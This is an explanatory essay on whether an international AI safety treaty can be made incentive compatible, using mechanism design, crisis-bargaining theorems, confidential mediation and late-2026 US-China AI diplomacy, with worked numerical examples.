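# Can an International AI Safety Agreement Be Made Incentive Compatible?

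## What makes an agreement incentive compatible

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept limits on developing AI systems that they consider dangerous. The limits might cap the computing power used to train a model, ban certain capabilities, or pause development for a time. People who want such limits fear the race, in which states develop AI without agreed limits and build systems that nobody has yet made safe. But no state wants to hold back alone, and each knows things about its own laboratories, costs and plans that its rivals do not. A state can misrepresent these to win better terms, or sign and then cheat. Economists call an agreement *incentive compatible* if each state does best by telling the truth and keeping its word, provided the others do too. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in 1972, and his work led to mechanism design, a field that has studied auctions, taxes,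 voting and disputes between states.

### A treaty that runs on declarations

Suppose two states sign a treaty that limits the computing power each may use to train AI in a year. Each state first declares itself "advanced" or "lagging". A state that declares itself advanced may use 100 units, and one that declares itself lagging may use 60. The drafters reason that an advanced state would never accept the lower cap. Neither state can inspect the other's laboratories.

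In an invented example, the treaty is worth 15 to a lagging state with the lower cap and 20 with the higher one. For an advanced state the values are 20 and 32, because it has the engineers and data centres to make good use of the extra units. These values leave out the harm that one state's higher cap does to the other, to keep the arithmetic simple. Both types prefer the higher cap, so both declare themselves advanced, and nobody can tell from the declarations which states really are.

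Now let the treaty charge a fee of 8, payable into a common fund, to any state that declares itself advanced.

| True type | Declares "lagging" (60 units, no fee) | Declares "advanced" (100 units, fee of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | 15 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Advanced | 20 | 32 − 8 = 24 |

Each type now does best by telling the truth, as it would with any fee between 5 and 12. Below 5, the lagging state goes back to overstating its capability. Above 12, the advanced state starts to understate its own. At a fee of 15, for example, it would net 17 by admitting its strength and 20 by hiding it. Either state may therefore have a reason to lie, depending on the terms. A treaty that froze each side at its declared level would encourage states to overstate their capability, while one that had the leader make the deepest cuts would encourage them to understate it.

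A state's *type* is what it privately knows about itself, which in the example is whether it is advanced or lagging. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turn reports and monitoring findings into limits, payments and penalties. In the example, the mechanism consists of two caps and a fee.

### Hidden types and hidden actions

The fee addresses only lies about capability. A state might declare its type honestly, pay the fee, and then train a model above its cap in a secret data centre. The secret run is a *hidden action*, one that others cannot directly see. Insurers face both problems, since an applicant may conceal an illness and a driver may take less care once insured.

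Drafters can discourage false declarations by setting the terms so that each type of state prefers the ones meant for it, as the fee did without inspectors. They can also ask for hard evidence, meaning proof that a state could produce only if its claim were true. Neither remedy prevents the secret run, because a state that declares honestly in January can still cheat in June. To deter that, the treaty needs monitoring backed by a penalty. If a secret run is worth 6 to an advanced state and monitors would catch it 40% of the time, the penalty must be at least 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 to remove the temptation, assuming the state keeps what it gained. Halving the chance of detection would double the minimum penalty.

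The mechanism must also deter plans that combine lying about type with cheating, which drafters can miss if they check the two temptations separately. Suppose the penalty is 16 and a secret run is worth only 1 to a lagging state, so inspectors check lagging states lightly and would catch a run there one time in ten. A truly lagging state has no reason to cheat, because it would risk an expected penalty of 1.6 for a gain of 1. An advanced state that declares its type honestly also has no reason to cheat, and merely lying about its type would reduce its payoff from 24 to 20. But if it poses as lagging and then carries out a secret run, which is worth 6 to it, its expected payoff is 20 + 6 − 1.6 = 24.4, slightly more than the 24 it gets by being honest.

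### Joining and staying

A state must also prefer joining the agreement to staying out. This is the *participation constraint*, and how hard it is to satisfy depends on when the state compares the two options.

Suppose the race is worth 30 to an advanced state if its rival is lagging and 10 if the rival is also advanced. With even odds, the race is worth 20 on average. The treaty with the fee of 8 gives the state 24, so it signs. Economists call this the *interim* comparison because the state knows its own type but not yet its rival's. If the declarations then show that the rival is lagging, the race is worth 30 against the treaty's 24, and the state wants to leave. The treaty therefore fails the *ex post* test, which a state applies after the terms are known.

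With these numbers, a better fee schedule fixes this problem. The treaty could charge an advanced state 1 when its rival declares itself lagging and 15 when its rival declares itself advanced. The state would net 31 in the first case and 17 in the second, in each case more than it would get by racing. The average fee is still 8, so a lagging state that must declare before it learns its rival's type still loses by pretending to be advanced. (If it learned the type first, it would lie whenever the rival was lagging, since 20 − 1 is more than the 15 it gets by being honest.) But if racing a lagging rival were worth 40, the treaty would have to pay the advanced state at least 8 to stay, and someone would have to fund that payment.

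Let u(r, t, s) be the payoff to a state of type t when it declares r and its rival, of type s, tells the truth. Let v(t, s) be its payoff in the race, and let E be the average over the rival's possible types.

- Incentive compatibility: E[u(t, t, s)] ≥ E[u(r, t, s)] for every type t and every declaration r.
- Interim participation: E[u(t, t, s)] ≥ E[v(t, s)] for every type t.
- Ex post participation: u(t, t, s) ≥ v(t, s) for every t and every s.

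The ex post condition is the stricter of the two on participation, because a good result against one kind of rival cannot offset a bad result against another.

### The revelation principle

Real negotiations involve more than one round of declarations. Before they commit to anything, states bargain, bluff, leak information, use intermediaries and send experts to investigate. When a simple treaty fails, people may hope that a better-designed one would succeed.

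The *revelation principle* makes that hope testable. It is the theorem that if any mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism in which states report their types truthfully can achieve it too. In an equilibrium, each state has a plan, and no state can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs.

The proof starts from an equilibrium of any procedure. Each state has a plan for what it would do if it were advanced and what it would do if it were lagging, including when it would bluff. A neutral clerk then receives both plans. Each state privately tells the clerk its type, and the clerk carries out that state's plan for that type, including any bluffs. If both states tell the truth, the outcome is the same as in the original procedure. If a lagging state claims to be advanced, the clerk does what an advanced state would have done. The lagging state could have done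 that itself in the original procedure, but its own plan was already its best choice, so it gains nothing by lying to the clerk.

A theorist who wants to know whether any treaty could work can thus ignore the drafting. It is enough to write down the inequalities for truth-telling and participation and ask whether any set of outcomes satisfies them all. Take the example again, but suppose that the states refuse to pay fees and that a declaration affects only the declaring state's own cap. A lagging state must not envy the cap for advanced states, so the cap for lagging states has to be at least as high. An advanced state must not envy the lagging state's cap, so the reverse holds too. The caps are equal. No appeals committee or extra round of talks will make them follow capability. (Drawing the caps by lot would not help either if every extra unit is worth the same to a state, since only the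 average cap would matter.)

Roger Myerson extended the principle in 1982 to cover hidden actions. In his version, the clerk also recommends what each state should do, and the states must find it best both to report truthfully and to follow the recommendation.

The theorem is more useful for ruling treaties out than for showing that one would work. If even an ideal clerk cannot make telling the truth a state's best choice, a weaker institution cannot either. A positive result holds only if someone can keep secrets and apply the rules without exception, as the clerk does. Even then, the good equilibrium may be one of several. Full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to give the intended outcome, is harder to achieve. The argument also needs care when hard evidence is available, because a state cannot tell every lie if some claims require proof.

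### Why sovereignty matters

Mechanism design developed around cases in which someone can enforce the rules. A winning bidder who refuses to pay may be taken to court, and a taxpayer cannot opt out of the tax system. States, however, can both opt out and refuse to pay. No court compels a state to sign a treaty, and arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw on notice. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice. A state that owes a fee or a penalty pays only if it prefers paying to the consequences of refusing.

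The example included a fee of 8 and a penalty of 16 but did not specify who would collect them. No outside power can compel sovereign states to keep an agreement, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each state must prefer keeping it to breaking it. A penalty must then be an action by the other state, such as resuming its own development, and it deters only if that state would really take it. Each such requirement adds another inequality, which leaves fewer outcomes that satisfy them all.

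### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. In September, during trade talks in the United States, officials held what China's Commerce Ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). American officials also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

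Presidents Trump and Xi took up the idea when Xi visited the White House later that month. The White House text, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The text said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version is almost the same, but it uses the term AI and says the next exchange will be "in November".

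On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

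It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders did reach an understanding about AI. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use it, and to launch no major military operation without a human taking part. But in his account of the trip, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor a working incident protocol. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work.

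An incident channel gives a state a contact to call when something goes wrong and leaves it free to train whatever it likes. Lonergan says the September package as a whole would likewise not restrain innovation on either side. For that reason, and because the package has no enforcement or verification, Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure (a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other) rather than as arms control. With no cap and no penalty, there is little to cheat on, which may be part of the reason the two governments could agree to it. Incentives still matter at one point, when a state has suffered a serious incident and must decide whether to report it, because a frank report could show its rival how capable the system was.

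A real limit would have to pass the participation test, and the public signs are poor. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Taken at face value, this suggests that the American government puts a high value on the race. But the evidence is weak, because a government that privately wanted a limit could also act reluctant in the hope of better terms. Xi's appeal is just as hard to interpret, because a state in second place gains from slowing the leader whether or not it intends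 to slow down itself.

### Four views

Theorists and analysts disagree about whether states in this position could ever agree on a limit that each would keep while reporting honestly.

- If a strong state can always fall back on the race and a weak one can pose as strong, no treaty text can guarantee that every type of state will sign and tell the truth.
- A mediator who hears each side in confidence, and passes on only part of what it hears, can sometimes achieve as much as an enforcer with the power to impose terms.
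- Monitoring can make restraint the better choice for each state, provided that it catches a secret advance early enough for the others to respond.
- Monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance would expose so many military and commercial secrets that states would refuse to allow it.

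## The view that hidden strength rules out a guaranteed agreement

The case against a guaranteed agreement comes from research that was originally about war, not AI. Economists and political scientists studied two states that dispute a prize, hide their strength from each other and can each choose to fight. They found that when fighting destroys little enough, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, even though both sides know that some settlement would leave them better off than fighting.

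### Two strong states and one prize

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two states disputing a prize worth 1. Each state is either strong or weak. It is strong with probability q and knows only its own type. Conflict shrinks the prize to θ. A strong state fighting a weak one expects a share p of what remains, and two states of the same type expect half each.

In the division example, θ = 0.8, p = 0.9 and q = 0.6. Conflict then has these values:

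| Own type | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival | Expected, not knowing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.528 |
| Weak | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.208 |

If the types were public, the states could always settle. Their conflict payoffs add up to 0.8 in every pairing, so settling would give them another 0.2 to share. For example, a strong state could take 0.8 and a weak one 0.2, and both would do better than by fighting.

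If types are hidden and a treaty rules out conflict completely, a state's share depends only on what the two states declare. Since a given share is worth the same to a weak state as to a strong one, both types prefer whichever declaration brings the larger expected share. If declaring "strong" brought more on average, every weak state would declare itself strong. The treaty must therefore give both types the same expected share. That share must be at least 0.528, because a strong state would otherwise fight. The two states' expected shares would then total at least 1.056, which is more than the whole prize of 1.

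The shortfall arises because weak states must receive more than their conflict payoff. If each type received exactly its conflict payoff, the two states would together receive 0.8 on average. But a weak state that can pass for strong must get 0.528 instead of 0.208, an extra 0.32. With two states, each weak 40% of the time, the extra averages 0.256 in total, while avoiding conflict saves only 0.2.

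A risk of conflict would help distinguish weak states from strong ones, because a weak state that bluffs and ends up fighting a strong one gets only 0.08. A guarantee of peace removes that risk, which is the only deterrent to bluffing.

### The theorem

Jeffrey Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, derived results of this kind without specifying who makes offers or in what order. He showed that when only one side has private information, the more that side expects from war, the more it gets from a settlement and the more likely war becomes. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, proved that when both sides can hide their strength and conflict destroys too little, every contract carries some chance of conflict.

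In Bester and Wärneryd's model, agreement cannot be guaranteed even with an enforcer. A state may refuse to sign, but once it has signed, a third party can hold it to the terms. The result also differs from Myerson and Satterthwaite's better-known impossibility theorem about a buyer and a seller who hide what a good is worth to them. That theorem applies only when trade would sometimes be wasteful, whereas in Bester and Wärneryd's model peace always leaves more to share than conflict does.

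Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, drop the enforcer. They define a crisis bargaining game as any procedure that ends in either a settlement or war. It has *voluntary agreements* if each state always has a move that leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Both sides know what war would cost each of them.
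- Each side privately knows its own strength, which is statistically independent of the other's.
- Greater strength never lowers a side's chance of winning, and it sometimes raises it.
- The two sides' combined costs of war are below a critical value.

Under these conditions, no crisis bargaining game with voluntary agreements has an equilibrium in which the probability of war is zero.

Peace can be guaranteed only if the combined costs of war reach a critical value, P₁ − P₂. P₁ is the chance of winning that the strongest type of state 1 expects against an unknown rival. P₂ is state 1's average chance of winning against the strongest type of state 2. In the division example these are 0.66 and 0.34, so the critical value is 0.32.

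The proof uses the revelation principle to extend the arithmetic above to every bargaining procedure, including counteroffers, arbitration and summits. Fey and Ramsay also account for what a state learns as it bargains. A generous offer might reveal that the rival is weak and tempt a strong state to fight. But the strong state's payoff from conflict, averaged over all the offers it could receive, is still 0.528, and its average settlement has to match that.

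*Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel 2019) considers disputes in which only one side has private information. It shows that, in a wide class of models, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can produce the same result as any longer negotiation. If states choose their bargaining procedures well, crises with ultimatums should then end in war no more often than other crises. Fey and Kenkel found no significant link between ultimatums and war in data on past crises. This is weak support for the theory, since noisy data could also hide a real link.

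### Why hidden costs do less harm

Uncertainty about costs is less of an obstacle to agreement than uncertainty about strength. Suppose both sides know that state 1 would win a war with probability p, but neither knows how much the other would suffer. An arbitrator can offer state 1 the share p and state 2 the rest. Each side then gets what it would win on average by fighting, without the losses of war. Even a state that would suffer nothing in a war has no reason to refuse. States of this type demand the most, and their demands, p and 1 − p, add up to exactly 1.

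When strength is hidden, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning need not sum to 1. In the division example, a strong state expects to win with probability 0.66, so if both states are strong, their estimates sum to 1.32. Both estimates are rational, because each state knows its own strength but not the other's.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the difference with two historical cases. In the 1930s, British officials had a fair idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its forces would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

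Guaranteeing peace has a drawback even with hidden costs. If a state's costs of war might be as low as zero, every peaceful equilibrium must give all types of that state the same expected share. A more resolute state can therefore do better than a less resolute one only under a procedure that carries some risk of war.

Both kinds of uncertainty would arise in talks about AI. A government's fear of an accident and its tolerance for the expense of racing are hidden costs. Unreleased models, secret training methods and undeclared data centres are hidden strength, because a rival's concealed lead lowers a government's own chance of winning. The information that laboratories guard most closely is therefore the kind that causes the harder problem.

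### How destructive the conflict must be

The impossibility disappears if conflict is destructive enough. In the division example a strong state expects 0.66θ from conflict, and two such demands fit within the prize if 1.32θ is at most 1. Bester and Wärneryd's general condition for two types is

θ ≤ 1 / (1 + (1 − q)(2p − 1)).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.758. A guaranteed agreement becomes possible once conflict destroys about 24% of the prize. At θ = 0.75, for instance, a strong state expects 0.495 from fighting and will accept half. (Fey and Ramsay's figure of 0.32 is higher because in their model each side pays a fixed cost whoever wins. In the division example the damage reduces the winner's prize, and each strong state expects to be the winner 66% of the time.)

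The threshold depends on how likely each state is to be strong, and in a direction that few people would guess:

| Chance that each state is strong | Share of the prize that conflict must destroy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 10% | 42% |

Peace is harder to guarantee when the states are probably weak. A strong state then expects to win easily and demands more, and the treaty must offer the same terms to every weak state that could pretend to be strong. If conflict would destroy more than half the prize, an equal split always works, however likely the states are to be weak.

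Outside money can also close the gap. In the division example, a third party could make a guaranteed settlement possible by adding 0.056 to the prize. Fey and Ramsay suggest that an international organisation or a superpower could pay such a subsidy. For a treaty between the United States and China, it is hard to think of a third party rich enough.

Bester and Wärneryd show that where a guaranteed agreement exists, a fixed split that ignores what the states say about themselves does as well as any other. An AI treaty of this kind would base its limits on public facts, such as published chip sales, and not on declared capability. The treaty would be fragile. If a strong state at θ = 0.75 learned from its spies that its rival was weak, it would expect 0.675 from conflict and refuse to settle for half.

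### Reading the conflict as an AI race

When the theorem is applied to AI, the prize is the economic and military advantages of advanced systems, and the conflict is the race to build them. The race wastes part of the prize through duplicated spending, accidents and systems released too early. The theorem's assumption that agreements are voluntary fits well, since either state can start racing without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay also report that their main results hold if fighting can pause for further talks, which suits a race that could last years. On this reading, hidden strength rules out a guaranteed agreement unless the race would destroy a substantial part of the prize. Several features of AI fit the theorem less well.

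A race might end in a catastrophe that ruins both states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The cost of losing control of such a system can exceed the whole value of winning safely, and if the states believe that cost is high enough, both do best to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has a similar result for two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and a further condition on how they discount the future is met, but perpetual racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

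A modest risk of this kind would change the division example substantially. Suppose the race has probability r of leaving both states with nothing. A strong state then expects (1 − r) × 0.528 from racing, and an equal split satisfies it once r reaches about 5.3%. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. At that level, the demands of two strong states add up to only 0.90.

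This solution works only if both states are known to take the risk seriously. If each might be strong and privately unafraid, a guaranteed agreement has to satisfy such a state too, and the demands return to 1.056. Fey and Ramsay left the case where states hide both strength and costs for later research, but the same steps apply. A treaty that relies on fear of catastrophe therefore needs evidence that the most ambitious governments share that fear.

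*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats such a shared conviction as likely among states willing to negotiate. It points out that leading AI figures in both the United States and China signed a public statement about the danger in 2023. But scientists' signatures are weak evidence of what governments believe, and a state may also negotiate to slow its rival.

States could also disagree about the risk after seeing the same evidence. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the two sides start from the same estimates and differ only in what each privately knows. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model of war in which the two sides start from different beliefs, and this difference is itself a fundamental cause of conflict. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, had accepted that such models are mathematically consistent but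 rejected Smith and Stam's reasons for preferring them.

For AI, disagreement about the risk of catastrophe seems too important to assume away, though it does not always prevent a deal. If one strong state puts the risk at 15% and the other at zero, they demand 0.449 and 0.528 of the prize, which add up to less than the whole. But the worried state gets the smaller share, so it has a reason to hide its worry.

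The prize may also be hard to divide. States can divide fishing waters, but perhaps only one can be the first to build a system that dominates all others. A coin toss would give each state half the prize on average, but the loser would get nothing and would break the deal, because racing would still be worth at least 0.08 to it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a catastrophe has to be for a stable pause to be possible. States might also accept money or access to the leader's systems instead of a share of the lead.

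The assumption that private information matters only if conflict breaks out may be the weakest part of the translation. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a settlement is worth the same to every type. But in the invented treaty with two caps, 40 extra units of computing were worth 12 to an advanced state and only 5 to a lagging one, so a fee could separate the types without any threat of conflict. A treaty that trades in things the types value differently might therefore fall outside the theorem, although it would still have to give a strong state as much as it would get from the race.

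Hidden intentions could make matters worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI and privately knows whether it would use that advantage to violate a rival's sovereignty. Because the rival doesn't know this, it cannot tell how much even peace would be worth to it.

States also have options between settlement and an all-out race, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres or restricting its access to chips. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, show that the link Banks found between strength and war can disappear when states have such options. In one of their examples, the stronger type is also better at limited attacks. It gets 0.3 from a limited attack and 0.2 from war, so it does not go to war. The weaker type gets 0.05 and 0.1, so it does. This result changes which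 type we should expect to fight, but it does not show that anyone can guarantee a settlement.

The talks may change the value of racing, because a state can keep training models while its diplomats negotiate. Fey and Kenkel exclude such cases from their analysis and give surprise attack as an example.

### A guarantee and a good chance

The theorem rules out certainty, but the chance of agreement can still be high, depending on how destructive the conflict would be. Bester and Wärneryd computed the lowest possible chance of conflict in an example where each side has four equally likely levels of strength. In that example, agreement can be guaranteed if conflict would leave no more than 71% of the prize.

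| Share of the prize left after conflict | Lowest possible chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| 73% | 11% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 85% | 53% |
| 90% | 83% |

Just past the threshold, the best procedure fails to produce an agreement about one time in nine. In the division example, where conflict destroys a fifth of the prize, it fails about one time in four. When conflict destroys only a tenth of the prize, it usually fails.

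In this example, the agreement fails only when both states are strong. Bester and Wärneryd's solution for two types never leads to conflict between two weak states, and with these numbers it also avoids conflict between a strong state and a weak one. If the same held for AI, the treaty would fail only when both states had advanced programmes, which may be when a race is most dangerous.

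## The view that a confidential mediator can replace an enforcer

No procedure can guarantee agreement in the division example, so the practical aim is to keep the chance of failure low. Sovereign states have no enforcer to help with this, but Hörner and colleagues found that in their model a mediator who can only make proposals prevents as much conflict as an arbitrator whose rulings are binding. The mediator hears each state in private and passes on only part of what each one says.

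They compare three procedures:

- In arbitration, each state chooses whether to take part. It then reports its type privately and must accept whatever the arbitrator decides.
- In mediation, the states also report privately, but either of them can reject the proposal and fight.
- In direct talks, the states announce their types to each other at the same moment. A lottery that both can observe may then end the talks, and either state can reject the terms.

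### What an arbitrator can achieve

In the best arbitration scheme for the division example, two weak states split the prize evenly. A strong state facing a weak one gets a share b, and the weak one gets the rest. Two strong states split the prize evenly with probability h, and otherwise the arbitrator gives up and they fight.

A strong state will take part only if it expects at least 0.528, its payoff from conflict. It meets a weak rival 40% of the time and a strong one 60% of the time, so

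0.4b + 0.6(0.40 + 0.10h) ≥ 0.528, which means b ≥ 0.72 − 0.15h.

A weak state must not gain by claiming to be strong. Its honest payoff is on the left and its payoff from bluffing on the right:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6(1 − b) ≥ 0.4b + 0.6(0.08 + 0.42h), which means b ≤ 0.752 − 0.252h.

If two strong states always settled, h would be 1, and b would have to be both at least 0.57 and at most 0.50, which is impossible, so some risk of breakdown is unavoidable. The highest h that satisfies both conditions is 0.032 ÷ 0.102, or about 0.314, and b is then about 0.673. Both states are strong 36% of the time, so conflict occurs with probability 0.36 × (1 − 0.314), or about 24.7%.

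The breakdowns come after both states claim to be strong because that is where they deter bluffing with the least loss to honest states. A truly strong state loses only 0.10 when talks with another strong state fail, since it gets 0.40 from conflict instead of 0.50. A weak state that claimed to be strong loses 0.42, because it gets only 0.08 from conflict with a strong rival.

### How a mediator matches the arbitrator

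A mediator cannot copy these terms because, unlike the arbitrator, it cannot hold a state to them. A strong state offered 0.673 would realise that its rival was weak and reject the offer, since it could expect 0.72 from conflict.

Instead, the mediator offers an unequal pair an even split about 21.4% of the time and otherwise offers the strong state 0.72. On average the strong state gets 0.786 × 0.72 + 0.214 × 0.50, which is again 0.673. Two strong states still receive the even split with probability 0.314.

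A strong state that is offered half cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. The chance of facing a weak rival and receiving this offer is 0.4 × 0.214, or 0.086, and the chance of facing a strong rival and receiving it is 0.6 × 0.314, or 0.188. Given the offer, the rival is therefore weak with probability 0.086 ÷ (0.086 + 0.188), or about 31%. Conflict is then worth 0.3125 × 0.72 + 0.6875 × 0.40 = 0.50, equal to the mediator's offer, so the strong state is just willing to accept.

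This concealment is impossible in direct talks. If both states tell the truth, a strong state knows when its rival is weak, and in that case the strong state must get 0.72. The weak state's condition then becomes 0.72 ≤ 0.752 − 0.252h, which limits h to about 0.127. Two strong states therefore settle only about one time in eight, and conflict rises to 0.36 × (1 − 0.127), or about 31.4%.

How much the mediator helps depends on how likely the states are to be strong. With the other numbers in the division example unchanged, the formulas of Hörner and colleagues give these chances of conflict:

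| Chance that each state is strong | With the best mediator | In the best truthful direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 55% | 27.2% | 28.8% |
| 60% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| 65% | 16.6% | 34.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

The mediator does better than direct talks only when the chance that a state is strong is between about 52% and 69%. Below that range, a strong state offered half would refuse, thinking its rival too likely to be weak, so the mediator cannot use an even split to hide weakness. Above it, every state accepts an even split without a mediator. The range widens as conflict destroys more of the prize. If less than about 71% of the prize survived a conflict, the mediator would do better than direct talks wherever a guaranteed agreement was impossible.

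Hörner and colleagues prove that states cannot match the mediator in a single exchange of messages, even if they sometimes bluff at random. Their simulations suggest that a second round does not help, but they have no proof for conversations of unlimited length.

### Walking away

When both states claim to be strong, the mediator must abandon the talks 69% of the time. Yet both states would then prefer an even split, worth 0.50, to conflict, worth 0.40. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to stay and propose that split. If the states expect this, bluffing becomes much less risky for a weak state.

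Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting does no better than direct talks. An arbitrator who cannot commit to quitting is useless, because they would always impose a settlement and a strong state would refuse to take part.

The evidence that real mediators can make this commitment is thin. For *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016) interviewed Gianluca Esposito, who had taken part in several international mediations, including some connected with the Bosnian war. He confirmed that mediators see the value of a credible threat to quit when the parties persist with excessive demands. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) consider the commitment plausible for professional mediators because they have long-term reputations to protect. But a mediator between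 two AI powers might handle only one such case in a lifetime, and would have to quit knowing that a race might follow.

The states must also be unable to reopen talks once the mediator has left. Meirowitz and colleagues assume this, partly because leaders who have threatened war in public find it hard to back down. The assumption is less convincing for an AI race, because diplomats can keep meeting during one.

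### What happened in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the scheme on 144 people, most of them students, who bargained in pairs over a resource that shrank to 70% of its value if they failed to agree. A computer mediator followed the optimal scheme, and participants could see its rules on screen.

Confidentiality made players more honest. When players were equally likely to be strong or weak, weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time to the mediator and 31% of the time to each other. But players did not reach agreement more often with the mediator. In theory the mediator could have secured agreement in 87.5% of cases, but the actual rate was significantly lower.

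Part of the explanation is that the same scheme has several equilibria, some with much more conflict than others. The scheme is also fragile, because a strong player who is offered half does equally well by accepting or fighting. In the division example, suppose 5% of weak states falsely claim to be strong. A strong state that is offered half can then expect 0.502 from conflict, so it should refuse. If every strong state refused such offers, conflict would occur about 48% of the time, far more often than in direct talks.

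A cautious mediator could allow for some lying by offering unequal pairs the even split less often, 15% of the time instead of 21% in the division example. To keep weak states honest, it would then have to let strong pairs settle only 26% of the time. If everyone told the truth, conflict would rise from 24.7% to 26.7%, still well below the 31.4% under direct talks. Strong states would keep accepting half until nearly a quarter of weak states were lying. That would be a considerable gain in safety for a small increase in conflict, but in the experiment more than 40% of weak players failed to admit their weakness even to the computer.

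Governments have more time and expertise than students in a 90-minute session. They also have more reason to doubt that the mediator will follow its published rules. Using a computer removed that doubt for the students.

### Hidden strength and hidden costs

The mediator's advantage depends on what the states are hiding. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, studied disputes in which each side knows the odds of victory but not the other's costs of war. They found that a mediator who learns only what the two sides choose to say can't achieve anything the sides couldn't achieve by talking directly.

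In their example, state 1 wins a war with probability p, and war would cost it 0.1. War would cost state 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only state 2 knows which. State 1 can demand p + 0.1, which state 2 will always accept, or p + 0.5, which state 2 will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand yields ½(p + 0.5) + ½(p − 0.1) = p + 0.2 on average, which is more than the p + 0.1 from the smaller one, so state 1 makes the larger demand and war follows half the time.

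A mediator who knew that state 2's costs were low could prevent the war by telling state 1. But if state 2 expected the mediator to tell state 1, it would claim low costs even when its costs were high. If the mediator kept the information to itself, state 2 could safely tell the truth, but state 1 would make the same demand as before.

Concealing a rival's strength makes a strong state more willing to settle because that strength affects what the state would get from fighting. A strong state that is unsure of its rival's strength expects less from conflict than one that knows its rival is weak, so it will settle for less. A rival's costs of fighting do not affect the state's own payoff from war, so concealing them does not make it more willing to accept an offer.

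Fey and Ramsay also analysed data on 688 crises between 1937 and 1984. Mediators who only carried information between the parties had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation did help. They cite Burcu Savun (2008), who estimated that mediation succeeds about 40% of the time when the mediator has good sources of its own and about 1% when it has none. These findings are discouraging for go-betweens in general, but they are only weak evidence against Hörner and colleagues because Fey and Ramsay sorted the crises by the kind of mediation, not by what the parties were hiding.

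Outside crisis bargaining, a mediator can sometimes elicit purely private information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study games in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it, as when firms raise their prices together. A mediator cannot get honest reports if the players who most want to act gain least when others act. It can if those players gain more than the others do, provided that some players differ enough from the average.

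This gives some hope that a mediator could work for AI when governments hide how much they fear an accident. A more fearful government would probably hold back more and value its rival's restraint more, which is the favourable case. But the model assumes that states respond to each other in a particularly simple way, and nobody has shown that AI powers do.

Dai and Merotto also find that players can often gain more by agreeing to share information before they know their own types than by reporting afterwards. This supports setting up a reporting system early, before each government knows whether it is ahead. It may already be too late for the United States and China to do so.

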